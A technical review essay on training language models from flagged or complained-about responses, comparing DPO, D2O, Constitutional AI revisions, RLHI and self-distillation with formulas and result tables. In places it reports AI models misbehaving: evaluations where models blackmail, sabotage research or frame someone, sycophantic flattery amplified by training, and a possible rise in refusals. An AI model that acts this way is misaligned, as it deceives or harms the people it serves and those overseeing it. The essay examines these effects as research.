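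In a small dataset, chance can also distort the target. Stephan and colleagues' toy problem had a million pairs for each possible action, whereas a real dataset often has one pair per prompt. Suppose that B and C are equally likely to be the chosen response, and the data contain 100 pairs with one of each. C could easily be the chosen response in 55 of them by chance. At β = 0.1, the target would then multiply the odds of C over B by (55/45)^10, which is about 7. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) finds more generally that DPO overfits the preference data despite the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and that it provably needs more data than necessary as a result.

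Chance probably affects habits less than it affects facts. The correct advice about ibuprofen may appear in one pair out of 20,000, but an opening that praises the question can appear in thousands. Training can therefore estimate the generator's tendency to praise quite accurately but gets only a noisy signal about any particular fact.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, although training on some prompts changes the answers to others. Stephan and colleagues tested this with instructions that should apply only in certain contexts, such as avoiding emojis in emails to a boss. They scored how much better a model followed an instruction where it applied, and how much its behaviour changed where it didn't. Plain DPO scored 0.33 on the first measure and 0.52 on the second, so the model changed more where it should have stayed the same. Adding loss terms that held the model to its old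 answers on unrelated prompts improved the scores to 0.56 and 0.15.

Finally, Kim and colleagues say that in real training, models often don't reach the optimum because their capacity is limited and optimisation is imperfect. According to the formula, a smaller β should also make the model follow the feedback more strongly. But when Stephan and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.05, the model followed the feedback less where it applied and more where it didn't.

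Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, analysed the effect of a limited amount of training. At the start, every pair has the same weight, so the first update follows the average difference between the chosen and rejected responses. They trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, using programs by GPT-4o that passed their tests as chosen responses and programs that failed as rejected ones. Failed programs from smaller models worked better than those from a model the same size as the one being trained. For a 14-billion-parameter model, replacing all the same-size model's failures with failures from a 1-billion-parameter model raised the success rate from 59.7% to 63.3%.

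Cai and colleagues attached the failed programs to the wrong prompts and shuffled their tokens, and the programs still helped more than gibberish of the same length. The target formula can't explain this, because shuffled code hardly overlaps with anything a good model would write. The model must have been learning something more general than which answer is better for each prompt.

Stopping training early only partly protects against the generator's habits. If the generator adds praise to most of its answers, the average difference between chosen and rejected responses includes praise from the first update. A short run should produce less flattery than the target distribution contains, but it still pushes the model toward flattery.

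### Whose preference is being learned?

When people flag the model's own answers, the formula splits the influence of people from that of the generator. Replacing μ(y) with π_ref(y) × f(y) gives:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [1/f(y)]^(1/β) × [g(y)/π_ref(y)]^(1/β)

The first factor is the model's old behaviour. The second contains people's flags, and the third contains every difference between the generator and the model. In the example with a separate generator, they combine as follows at β = 1:

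| Comparison | Factor from people's flags | Factor from the generator | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 10 | 7.6 | 76 |
| C over A | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| C over B | 1 | 2.63 | 2.63 |

People and the generator both favour the warnings over the harmful answer. People have no preference about the praise, so the generator's preference decides the result.

Both influences have the same exponent, so changing β can't strengthen one relative to the other. Lowering β removes harmful answers more thoroughly but also amplifies the generator's habits. Raising it limits those habits but also reduces the effect of the flags. The only ways to change the balance are to choose a generator that differs less from the model or to remove the unwanted differences from the pairs.

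Experiments suggest that the chosen response often matters more than the rejected one. Pan and colleagues had a reward model grade five answers to each prompt from worst to best, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of these answers. They measured the results with a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length.

| Training on the UltraFeedback prompts | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|
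| None | 12.7 |
| Worst answer rejected, chosen answer varied from low to best | 25.8 to 36.5 |
| Best answer chosen, rejected answer varied | 33.6 to 36.5 |
| Best answers only, with no rejected answers | 35.8 |

The quality of the chosen answers made a difference of almost 11 points, and the quality of the rejected ones about 3. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best answers alone did nearly as well as the best preference training. If the same were true of training on flags, most of the change in the model would come from the chosen answers, which nobody approved.

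That conclusion would be too strong, though. AlpacaEval measures general quality, and a model could do well on it while still giving the harmful answer that people flagged. One model also graded the answers and another judged the results, so shared biases may have made the chosen half look more important. Cai and colleagues found that the source of the rejected responses can matter too, at least for code.

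The generator's preferences are partly human ones, since its developers trained it on people's judgments, and this may be a good reason to trust it about drug interactions. But even someone who approved of everything the generator does, including praising the question 60% of the time, wouldn't have approved a model that does so 99.99% of the time. That figure comes from the exponent, and neither the people who flagged responses nor the people who trained the generator chose it.

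A developer can make a rough forecast for any habit that is easy to count. Suppose praise opens 30% of the model's usual answers, 30% of the flagged responses and 40% of the replacements. The odds of praise are 0.43 in the flagged responses and 0.67 in the replacements, which is 1.56 times as high. At β = 0.1, the target multiplies the model's original odds by 1.56^10, or about 83, so praise would open 97% of answers. If praise opened only 35% of the replacements, the target would still be 81%. The calculation is exact only if the habit is unrelated to everything else in the responses, and a real run will usually fall short of the target. But it takes only a few minutes, and a gap too small to notice when reading a few dozen pairs can still matter.

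## Using the model's own fresh answers as chosen responses

The main reason to use the model's own fresh answers as chosen responses is that habits that don't affect flagging should stay as common as they were before training.

Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), a 2024 method from Duan and colleagues, addresses the problem of missing approval more directly than any other work. They tested it on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how it would perform today. But the experiments vary the flags and the generated answers separately, which helps show what each contributes.

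### How D2O works

For each prompt, D2O sets one human-flagged response against K generated ones. With c₁ to c_K as the generated responses and y_r as the flagged one, the loss is:

loss = −log σ( β × average over i of log[π_θ(c_i | x) / π₋(c_i | x)] − α log[π_θ(y_r | x) / π₊(y_r | x)] )

The setting α plays the same role for the flagged response as β does for the generated ones. The loss also uses two reference models, π₋ and π₊. The first should be more harmful, such as the original model, and the second safer, such as a copy from later in training. In their main experiment, however, Duan and colleagues used the original model for both and set α and β to 0.1, so their loss differed from DPO's only in the averaging.

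Suppose K is 3 and the model is partway through training on the ibuprofen prompt. The log-probability of the flagged "Yes, that's fine" has fallen by 10. Two of the generated answers are good warnings, and their log-probabilities have risen by 20 and 10. The third is bad advice, which the model still sometimes gives, and its log-probability has fallen by 15.

D2O averages the three changes to get 5, multiplies by 0.1, and subtracts the flagged response's −1.0, which gives a difference of 1.5. All three generated answers get the same weight in the next update. DPO would treat them as three separate pairs, with differences of 3, 2 and −0.5 and weights of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.62. It would push hardest towards the bad advice, because that is the pair the model seems to rank in the wrong order.

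Averaging therefore limits the damage from an occasional bad sample, but it doesn't correct for features that all the samples share. If all the generated answers open with praise and the flagged one doesn't, training on the average pushes the model towards praise, just as training on a single answer would.

### What the theorem proves

Duan and colleagues prove that minimising the D2O loss approximately fits a Bradley-Terry model that compares two distributions, the language model's answers and the flagged responses. They define the reward of a distribution as the average reward of its responses. D2O therefore learns a preference for the language model's answers as a group over the flagged responses as a group.

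According to the theorem, the group-level preference is also at least as strong as the average preference over individual pairs. The proof moves an average inside σ, which is only sure to work when the differences are positive. With differences of −4, −4 and 5, σ of the average is 0.27, which is lower than the average of the three σ values, 0.34. The step always works for log σ, which the loss uses, so D2O's loss is never higher than DPO's average loss on the same responses. In the ibuprofen example, the two losses are 0.20 and 0.38. The lower loss doesn't mean that D2O trains a better model, since a different formula can give a lower number for the same model.

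The theorem also shows that, with a single reference model, the loss includes a penalty for drifting from that model. The penalty applies both when the trained model gives high probability to responses that the reference model rarely produces and when it gives low probability to responses that the reference model often produces. This is a reasonable argument that D2O should forget less than a method that only lowers the probability of flagged text.

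None of this shows that people would approve of the generated answers. The derivation assumes only that people prefer the model's answers to the flagged ones on average. Suppose the flagged responses have a reward of −2, while half of the model's answers have a reward of 3 and the other half −5. The model's average is −1, so the assumption holds, even though half of its answers are worse than the ones people flagged.

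Duan and colleagues expect such bad samples to disappear during training, because an improving model will write better ones. But sampling during training was slow, so they generated most of the answers beforehand. The chosen responses in their main experiment therefore came mostly from the model before it had improved.

### Results on a small model

The main experiment used Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model that Duan and colleagues describe as unaligned. They took 14,016 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one human-flagged response, and generated 11 answers to each prompt, which gave 154,176 chosen responses. Reward models scored the results for harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better), on scales with no natural unit. GPT-4 also compared each model's answers with the original Alpaca's.

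| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent on flagged responses | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO on human pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO on flagged responses and generated answers | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D2O on the same responses | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

Gradient ascent is the simplest way to use flags. It reverses ordinary training, so each update makes the flagged text less likely. In Duan and colleagues' run, Alpaca's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 38.61 before and 38.63 after. The model seems to have changed very little, although they describe the result as catastrophic unlearning. The run also included training on truthful answers to protect the model, which may have limited the change.

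The two DPO rows use the same flagged responses. Replacing the human-preferred responses with Alpaca's own generated answers lowered harmfulness by almost two points and made the model more helpful. This is striking because nobody had approved Alpaca's answers, although the human-preferred responses were a weak baseline, since many were unsafe. Even DPO on the full dataset of roughly 300,000 human pairs only reached −3.16.

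D2O lowered harmfulness further, but helpfulness fell from −11.86 to −13.17. Plain DPO on the same responses achieved about three quarters of D2O's reduction in harmfulness and lost almost no helpfulness, so a developer who needs useful answers could reasonably prefer it.

The harmfulness scores are probably biased toward every method that used the human labels, because the scorer was trained on safety labels from the same dataset. The scorer also agreed with only about 70% of the labels in a held-out test. GPT-4's judgments are a partial check, but it was instructed to put harmlessness first.

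Duan and colleagues also had two students compare how Alpaca, D2O and the model trained on the full human dataset answered 200 test prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The students rated D2O's answers the most harmless and about as helpful as those of the model trained on the full dataset. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement). But they got through 600 answers in about two and a half hours, or 15 seconds per answer, which is enough to notice a dangerous suggestion but not to check advice carefully. They also read only these test answers, not the 154,176 chosen responses used in training, which would have taken about 640 hours at that pace.

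### Where the good content came from

Duan and colleagues added a different moral instruction to Alpaca's prompt for each of the 11 answers. Most were to avoid harmful, illegal, racist or sexist content. One was to write an answer suitable for children, and another was to use "the tone and empathy of a thoughtful, caring, sensitive friend or therapist". The researchers removed the instructions before training, so the model learned to answer as if it had received them.

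They then removed one part of the method at a time.

| Version of D2O | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| No new samples during training | −4.21 | −13.12 | 61.8% |
| No generated answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| No moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

Without the instructions, about 95% of the reduction in harmfulness disappeared. GPT-4 preferred the trained model to Alpaca 21.8% of the time and Alpaca about 20% of the time, and the rest were ties. This result was worse than leaving out the generated answers, which suggests that Alpaca's uninstructed answers cancelled much of the effect of the flags.

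This may seem to conflict with the target distribution, in which frequently flagged answers become rare when the chosen responses are fresh samples, but training probably stopped long before reaching that target. Suppose Alpaca answers these prompts harmfully 80% of the time without an instruction and 20% of the time with one, and all the flagged responses are harmful. Without instructions, the chosen responses are then harmful 20 percentage points less often than the rejected ones. With instructions, the difference is 80 points. Early updates follow the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, so the instructions would make the push away from harm about four times as strong. The percentages are invented, but Alpaca was bad enough at these prompts for something like this to be plausible.

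Most of what the model learned from D2O about good answers came from eleven sentences written by researchers and from Alpaca's interpretation of them. Duan and colleagues list this dependence on instructions as a limitation. They also changed the start of the paper's subtitle from "Alignment without Human Positive Samples" in the preprint to the fairer "Alignment with Human Negative Samples" in the conference proceedings.

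The instructions also weaken the original reason for using the model's own answers, because an instructed model is a different generator and answers differently. Some of the chosen responses came from a request to sound like a therapist, though nobody had flagged an answer for failing to sound like one. In one published example, a user asks for the home address of a company's founder. The D2O model replies that it understands the user's aims, declines, and suggests contacting the company's customer service. It was right to refuse, and Duan and colleagues count such friendly suggestions as an advantage, but this one doesn't suit a request for a founder's home address.

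A second experiment, on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini, supports the same conclusion. The model had already been through preference training, so there was little harm left to remove. D2O lowered its harmfulness from −14.93 to −15.13 and raised its helpfulness from −4.02 to −2.16. Duan and colleagues then had the model correct its own answers and used GPT-4o to select the good ones. With these as chosen responses, harmfulness was only slightly lower, at −15.35, but helpfulness rose to 0.78. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the corrections from that of GPT-4o's selection.

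For Phi-3, the flags may not have mattered much. Ordinary fine-tuning on the generated answers alone scored −15.50 for harmfulness and −0.80 for helpfulness, better than standard D2O on both. The flags did help the weaker models. On Qwen2-1.5B, for example, D2O brought harmfulness down from 5.61 to −3.81, while fine-tuning on the generated answers only brought it down to −0.71. Three small models aren't enough to establish that this pattern continues, but if it does, flags from a general safety dataset will add little to a strong current model, and its behaviour will depend even more on the chosen responses.

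### Calming Gemma with 280 pairs

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) applied a similar method to a stronger model with a more unusual fault. When a user keeps rejecting its answers, Google's Gemma 3 writes text that reads like distress, with apologies, self-criticism and sometimes pages of sad faces. A judge scored responses for frustration from 0 to 10. After seven rejections, over 70% of conversations with the 27-billion-parameter version reached 5 or more, compared with under 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. In *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, Dhoot and Shah found that the newer Gemma 4 shows much less of this behavior, but they couldn't tell what had changed.

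To get calm answers, Soligo and colleagues gave Gemma impossible number puzzles and added reassurance to the user's messages, such as a reminder that proving a puzzle impossible also counts as a win. This reduced the average frustration score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or more. So they kept only conversations in which every response scored 0 or 1, then deleted the reassurance. They paired 280 of these calm responses with responses that had scored at least 3, and trained Gemma on the pairs once with DPO at β = 0.1.

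In this case, a model also judged the rejected responses. People decided that frustration was a fault and wrote the scoring rules, but they didn't flag individual answers. A second model's scores were within one point of the judge's for 78% of a sample, so the scores weren't just peculiar to one model.

The average share of high-frustration responses fell from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement carried over to ordinary questions, hostile users and longer conversations, none of which were in the training data. Only 33 of the 280 rejected responses had scored 5 or more. DPO's tendency to overshoot its data was useful here, because training on mostly mild examples almost eliminated the severe cases.

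Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the chosen responses without any rejected ones, didn't reduce frustration when Soligo and colleagues tried it on 650 calm responses mixed with general instruction data. A second version, with calm answers in the style of an enthusiastic teacher, increased frustration slightly. The fine-tuned models also wrote longer answers, averaging 836 and 1,074 words on one set of puzzles, compared with 447 for the original model and 433 after DPO. The researchers suspect that the extra text left more room for emotional language. DPO may have avoided this because the same model wrote both responses in each pair, so much of its usual style appeared in both and cancelled out.

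Soligo and colleagues checked for side effects more thoroughly than Duan and colleagues had. Scores didn't fall on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning, truthfulness or emotional understanding. In open-ended conversations where another model tried to provoke it, the trained Gemma expressed about as much negative emotion as comparable models from other companies. Measurements inside the network suggested that the training had reduced its representations of negative emotion as well as its expression of it, although nobody has a reliable way to detect a hidden emotion in a model.

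The training worked less well when the researchers started Gemma's reply with very distressed text, as 38% of the continuations still scored 5 or more. Gemma often couldn't get out of a spiral, even though it had learned not to start one.

### The calm answer that still apologises

Soligo and colleagues published extracts from three of their pairs, which show what the judge let through. In the first, the user has asked Gemma to make 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without ever reaching 150, and has rejected two attempts.

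The rejected response, which scored 3, says Gemma is "deeply frustrated" with its repeated failures and apologises for wasting the user's time. It then lists the numbers and the rule correctly and starts again.

The chosen response scored 0, which is supposed to mean no negative emotion. It tells the user they are "*absolutely* right to challenge me again" and adds, "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase." It apologises more than once and says it deeply appreciates the user's questioning. It reviews its previous solution, 100 + 25 + 6 + (4 × 2), finds that the total is 139, and blames a simple addition error without noticing that the puzzle has no 2.

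A person asked to approve this answer would probably have refused. The judge's instructions mentioned only negative emotion. They covered "I feel terrible", which the judge missed, but not the flattery or the illegal number. The rejected response is arguably better on the arithmetic.

One bad pair in 280 does little harm, and both responses tell the user they are right and apologise, so the effects of those habits on training partly cancel. The thanks are more worrying, because the chosen response expresses appreciation for being challenged in all three published pairs, and none of the rejected extracts do. One chosen response tells the user that asking for a second check is "the heart of good problem-solving". The reassuring prompts, which told Gemma to stay positive, may well have encouraged this. After training, Gemma's most frustrated answer to the long puzzles began, "You are relentless,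 and I appreciate that!"

Three extracts and one sample aren't enough to tell whether the training amplified the habit. A count across all 280 pairs would be quick and worth doing, because none of the side-effect checks would have caught the problem. The test conversations include users who reject correct answers, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and a model that cheerfully agreed with them would still get a perfect score for calm.

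Another of the published pairs has a more basic fault, because its two responses answer different puzzles when both were supposed to answer the same one. The chosen response tries to make 57 cents from six coins, while the rejected response applies a list of operations to $16. The mistake may be only in the appendix, but anyone reading the pairs would spot it.

### Writing the calm answers outside the argument

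In *gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion*, a 2026 follow-up, Shah obtained calm answers from the same model in a different way. Shah collected 1,868 conversations in which a response had scored 5 or more, had Gemma answer each original question alone, without the rejections, and then trained it to give that answer at the end of the full conversation. This was supervised fine-tuning, so no rejected response was paired with each answer. Some answers were also lightly rewritten for tone, and the paper that followed, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), lists this editing as part of the method.

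Total frustration over 20 rejections fell by 86%, so supervised training can work. Training only on the ordinary instruction data that Shah mixed in also reduced frustration somewhat, so part of the effect came from that data.

When a model answers a bare question, it has no challenge to thank the user for and no failure to apologise for. In Shah's published example, the trained model responds to the thirteenth rejection by reworking the puzzle and giving the correct answer, without thanks or apology. It also ignores the user's objection, which could be just as annoying in a real conversation. Gemma wrote its own chosen responses in both experiments, but the messages it was answering affected which habits those responses contained.

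Shah also tested for changes that Soligo and colleagues hadn't measured. In a test where the prompt hints at a wrong answer, the model's resistance to sycophancy rose from 65% to 70.75%. On a separate set of biases the overall result hardly changed, but the model gave biased answers 14.4 percentage points more often when the prompt contained a distracting argument. It also refused 87% of harmful requests, up from 49%, although the training was about staying calm under rejection. Shah welcomes that change, which is clearly an improvement, but none of the tests measured whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

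## Having the model revise the flagged response

The developer shows the model its flagged response and a reason to change it, which may be a general principle or one user's complaint, and asks for a better version. The revision becomes the chosen response, and the flagged response becomes the rejected one. If the model instead wrote a fresh answer without being told what was wrong, it could repeat the mistake.

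Suppose the user in the ibuprofen example replies, "Doesn't that interfere with some blood pressure drugs?" The generator sees the question, the flagged "Yes, that's fine" and the complaint, and writes an answer with a warning. The developer then deletes the complaint, so the training pair contains only the original question and the two answers. Most models can already correct themselves after a complaint, and training on this pair should teach the model to give the corrected answer without one.

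### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

The procedure comes from the first stage of Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues described in 2022. They took a model trained to be helpful but not to be harmless, and gave it prompts intended to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model what is harmful about its answer, and it replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it calls hacking an invasion of privacy, advises strongly against it and warns of legal trouble.

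The instruction was only to remove harmful content. The tone and the warning about the law came from the model.

Bai and colleagues ran this cycle four times on each of 182,831 prompts, about three quarters of which were written by a model. Each time, they drew one of 16 principles at random. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and the benefit of later ones was less obvious. A preference model trained on human comparisons scored each further revision higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness.

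The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful anyway. Skipping the critique made no noticeable difference for large models, although it hurt small ones. Using more principles didn't improve the harmlessness scores. The large models seem to have relied more on a general idea of what a harmless answer looks like than on the particular criticism.

In this stage, Bai and colleagues used supervised training to fine-tune a model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. They did not use the original responses as rejected responses. A model trained this way shows the reviser's habits about as often as they appear in the revisions, whereas DPO can exaggerate them.

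Anthropic has since replaced the list of standalone principles that its model, Claude, revised against. The constitution it published in January 2026 instead explains why the company wants Claude to behave in certain ways. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and responses, and to rank possible responses.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such dataset, in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude drafts and improves the user's question, answers it under instructions to follow the constitution, and then rewrites the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. The researchers tested models on fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases before this training and about 1% afterwards. When the researchers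 left out the final rewrite, the trained model still misbehaved in 19% of cases, so almost all the benefit depended on that step.

Anthropic's published recipe still includes revision, along with reinforcement learning and training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the constitution. The training on rewritten answers is still supervised, and the first draft isn't used as a rejected response.

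### Revising answers that users complained about

Jin and colleagues replaced the principles with complaints from real users. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), uses WildChat conversations in which the user seemed to be asking again because an answer fell short. The model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B, revises the answer in light of the user's next message. DPO then trains it to prefer the revision.

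Llama's instructions for revising are to follow safety guidelines whatever the user suggests, not to make the answer much longer unless the user wants that, and not to mention the feedback. Without that last rule, a revision might open by apologising for a mistake its readers never saw. During training, the prompt also includes a short list of the user's preferences, which a model infers from their conversations.

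The users had complained about ChatGPT's answers, but Jin and colleagues didn't want to train Llama on text from OpenAI's models. They kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to go between them. The rejected responses are therefore Llama's, and nobody flagged them. In one WildChat conversation, a user asks for a 2,000-word essay, gets roughly 1,500 words, and objects, "i said 2000 + word". If Llama's essay was already long enough, the complaint doesn't apply to it, and the pair may just teach the model to write more.

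A reward model then removed every pair in which the revision scored lower than the original. Further rules removed pairs in which the rejected response was short, scored badly, or scored much lower than the revision, because unclear prompts tend to produce such pairs. But these rules also remove some of the clearest failures. The ibuprofen pair, for example, would be removed because its rejected response, "Yes, that's fine", is far below the minimum length.

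In the evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model compared the new answers with ChatGPT's originals on conversations from 100 users, taking each user's inferred preferences into account. The table also shows scores on two general benchmarks.

| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT's originals | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
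| Rewrites with the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Best and worst of 64 answers, by reward model | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

The rewrites without the complaint are fresh answers, because Llama saw neither the complaint nor its earlier attempt. Both responses in each pair are therefore Llama's answers to the same conversation, and training on such pairs teaches a model nothing on average unless something distinguishes the two. Jin and colleagues' description implies that they applied the same filter here, keeping only pairs in which the reward model scored the chosen response at least as high as the rejected one. If so, most of that 13.8-point gain probably reflects the reward model's preferences.

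Seeing the old answer and the complaint added another 5.7 points, or about 30% of the total gain. It helped more on the first request of a conversation, where the win rate rose from 47.2% to 57.0%, than on later turns, where it rose from 45.9% to 49.9%. One would expect this if the model had learned to anticipate what users would otherwise have to ask for.

On the general benchmarks, the complaint added only 0.5 and 1.2 points. It raised the AlpacaEval score from 31.0% to 38.5% before the correction for length, but most of that gain disappeared after the correction. This suggests that the complaints taught the model to write longer answers, even though the revision instructions discouraged this.

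Jin and colleagues report that training on unfiltered rewrites gained only 2.5 points on the users' conversations and 3.3 on the benchmarks, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 after filtering. The filtered figures don't match their main results, which imply gains of 19.5 and 22.1, but filtering makes a large difference on either set of numbers. Using only the reward model worked much better than using only the complaints. The last row of the table also shows that ranking 64 answers by reward nearly matched the best rewrites without using a complaint about any particular answer. Any biases in the reward model would therefore strongly influence the result.

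Jin and colleagues also asked ten people to judge 50 turns each without knowing which model had written which answer. The participants preferred the model trained on rewrites that used the complaint to the original Llama 72.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the whole procedure improved the model, but it doesn't show that the complaints helped, because the participants didn't compare that model with the one trained without the complaints.

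### When the user only points at the mistake

In another RLHI experiment, Jin and colleagues took 10,000 incorrect maths solutions from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. A simulated user pointed to the first bad step with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but never gave the correction. Llama rewrote the solutions and was then trained with DPO to prefer its rewrites.

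Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The largest improvement was on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where accuracy rose from 26.3% to 33.1% even though the training conversations covered only maths.

This is encouraging for anyone whose flags show where an answer went wrong but not how to fix it. But the experiment did not test Llama rewriting the solutions without the hint, so we don't know how much the hint contributed. A different model wrote the rejected solutions, so Llama may have learned partly from differences in style. Jin and colleagues also don't describe checking whether the rewritten solutions were correct, although maths problems have known answers.

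The simulated users were also more reliable than real ones, because human annotators had found the errors for them. A real user may insist that a correct step is wrong. A generator that follows the complaint would then replace a good answer with a bad one, and training would teach the model to make the user's mistake without being prompted. RLHI instructs Llama to resist unsafe suggestions but gives no instruction about false ones, so the reward model has to catch these pairs.

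### Using what the user privately thought

A user's next message often leaves out what bothered them. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin and colleagues had a judge score, again from 1 to 5, how fully each next message covered the user's private reaction to the last answer. The average score was 2, meaning minimal overlap. One participant, an inexperienced international traveller, asked for help preparing for a trip and got a standard checklist. Privately, they found it generic and noticed that it left out the conference they were going to. Their next message only asked for a structured breakdown. A generator given only this message could produce a structured list that still left out the conference.

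The researchers tested whether the private notes lead to better training data. They had GPT-5.4 revise unsatisfactory answers using either the user's note or next message, then used DPO to train a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, to prefer the revisions. They measured the results on Arena-Hard with a correction for style.

| Source of the complaint | Pairs | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 22.5% |
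| Next message, WildChat | 1,000 | 41.5% |
| Next message, *ThoughtTrace* | 450 | 43.6% |
| Private thought, *ThoughtTrace* | 1,000 | 48.1% |

The private thoughts gave the best result, but they also supplied more than twice as many pairs, so the comparison doesn't show that a thought leads to a better revision than a message does. The researchers would need to have the same answers revised both ways to test that.

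The next messages alone produced 21.1 of the 25.6 points gained. Some of that improvement may not have depended on the complaints, because GPT-5.4 is far stronger than the model in training and would probably have written good answers without them. The experiment doesn't test GPT-5.4 without the complaints, but the RLHI results suggest that doing so could have produced much of the gain.

Arena-Hard also can't show whether the revisions fixed what had bothered the participants. The traveller could have judged in a few seconds whether the new answer addressed the conference. Asking participants to approve or reject the revisions would have taken little effort and turned some of the chosen responses into endorsed ones.

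### Learning from a complaint without writing a new answer

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of self-distillation that doesn't require the model to rewrite its answer. The method compares how likely the model is to write its original answer with and without the user's next message in its context, then shifts the model towards what it would say with that message in context.

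Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's next message. Each token yᵢ of the answer gets a score, called its advantage:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

To calculate the term with o, the researchers add the user's message to the prompt, describe it as a future message, and tell the model to use it as guidance. The advantage is positive when the message makes a token more likely, and training then raises that token's probability. When the advantage is negative, training lowers the token's probability.

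In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 0.6 and the comma after it 0.8. When the model also sees the complaint, "YES" rises to 0.7 and the comma falls to 0.1. The advantages are log(0.7/0.6) = 0.15 for "YES" and log(0.1/0.8) = −2.08 for the comma. Training therefore barely changes the correct part of the answer but strongly discourages the model from continuing after it.

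A thumbs-down on the whole answer wouldn't distinguish the "YES" from the rest. A rewrite would, but it could also introduce new wording unrelated to the complaint. Self-distillation never trains on a newly written answer, so there is no chosen response for anyone to approve.

The researchers trained four models on about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. The table gives scores before and after training.

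| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and code | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

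Most of the gains are small, but they required no reward model, filter for good rewrites or new text. The answers in the logs came from older OpenAI models, and fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate them lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. The improvement therefore came from the users' reactions, not from copying the answers.

The only decline of more than 0.1 points was Qwen3-4B's drop from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and code. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret users' messages less reliably. That may be right, but the same model had by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares general answers. Perhaps it learned more about making answers appealing than about making them correct.

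The method also handles messages that aren't feedback. When a user follows a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the advantages are close to zero because the question is unrelated to the email. When trained on a random sample of WildChat instead of WildFeedback, Qwen3-8B still improved slightly on AlpacaEval and IFEval, but it lost 0.6 points on maths and code. A developer could therefore use this method without first separating complaints from other messages, a task that models do badly.

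This method doesn't solve the problem of complaints that apply to only one user. In one example, a user asks for a friendly email to a teammate and then wants it rewritten in a formal tone. Words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative advantages, and training makes the model's future work emails more formal for everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't distinguish an honest complaint from an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's message.

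### Why self-distillation still depends on the model's reading

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that their method increases the user's hidden reward. The argument assumes that the model treats the user's message as evidence and updates its answer by Bayes' rule, so that answers become more likely if they would have led to that message.

The assumption that the model follows Bayes' rule is idealised, and the wet-water example shows that the method can't work that way. "I said YES or NO only" is a likely reply to "YES, water is wet" and a very unlikely one to "YES". Given that complaint, a model that followed Bayes' rule would assign more probability to the long answer, and training would reinforce the mistake. The model instead treats the complaint as an instruction, because the prompt tells it to. What it learns therefore depends on how it interprets that instruction,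 just as a rewrite does.

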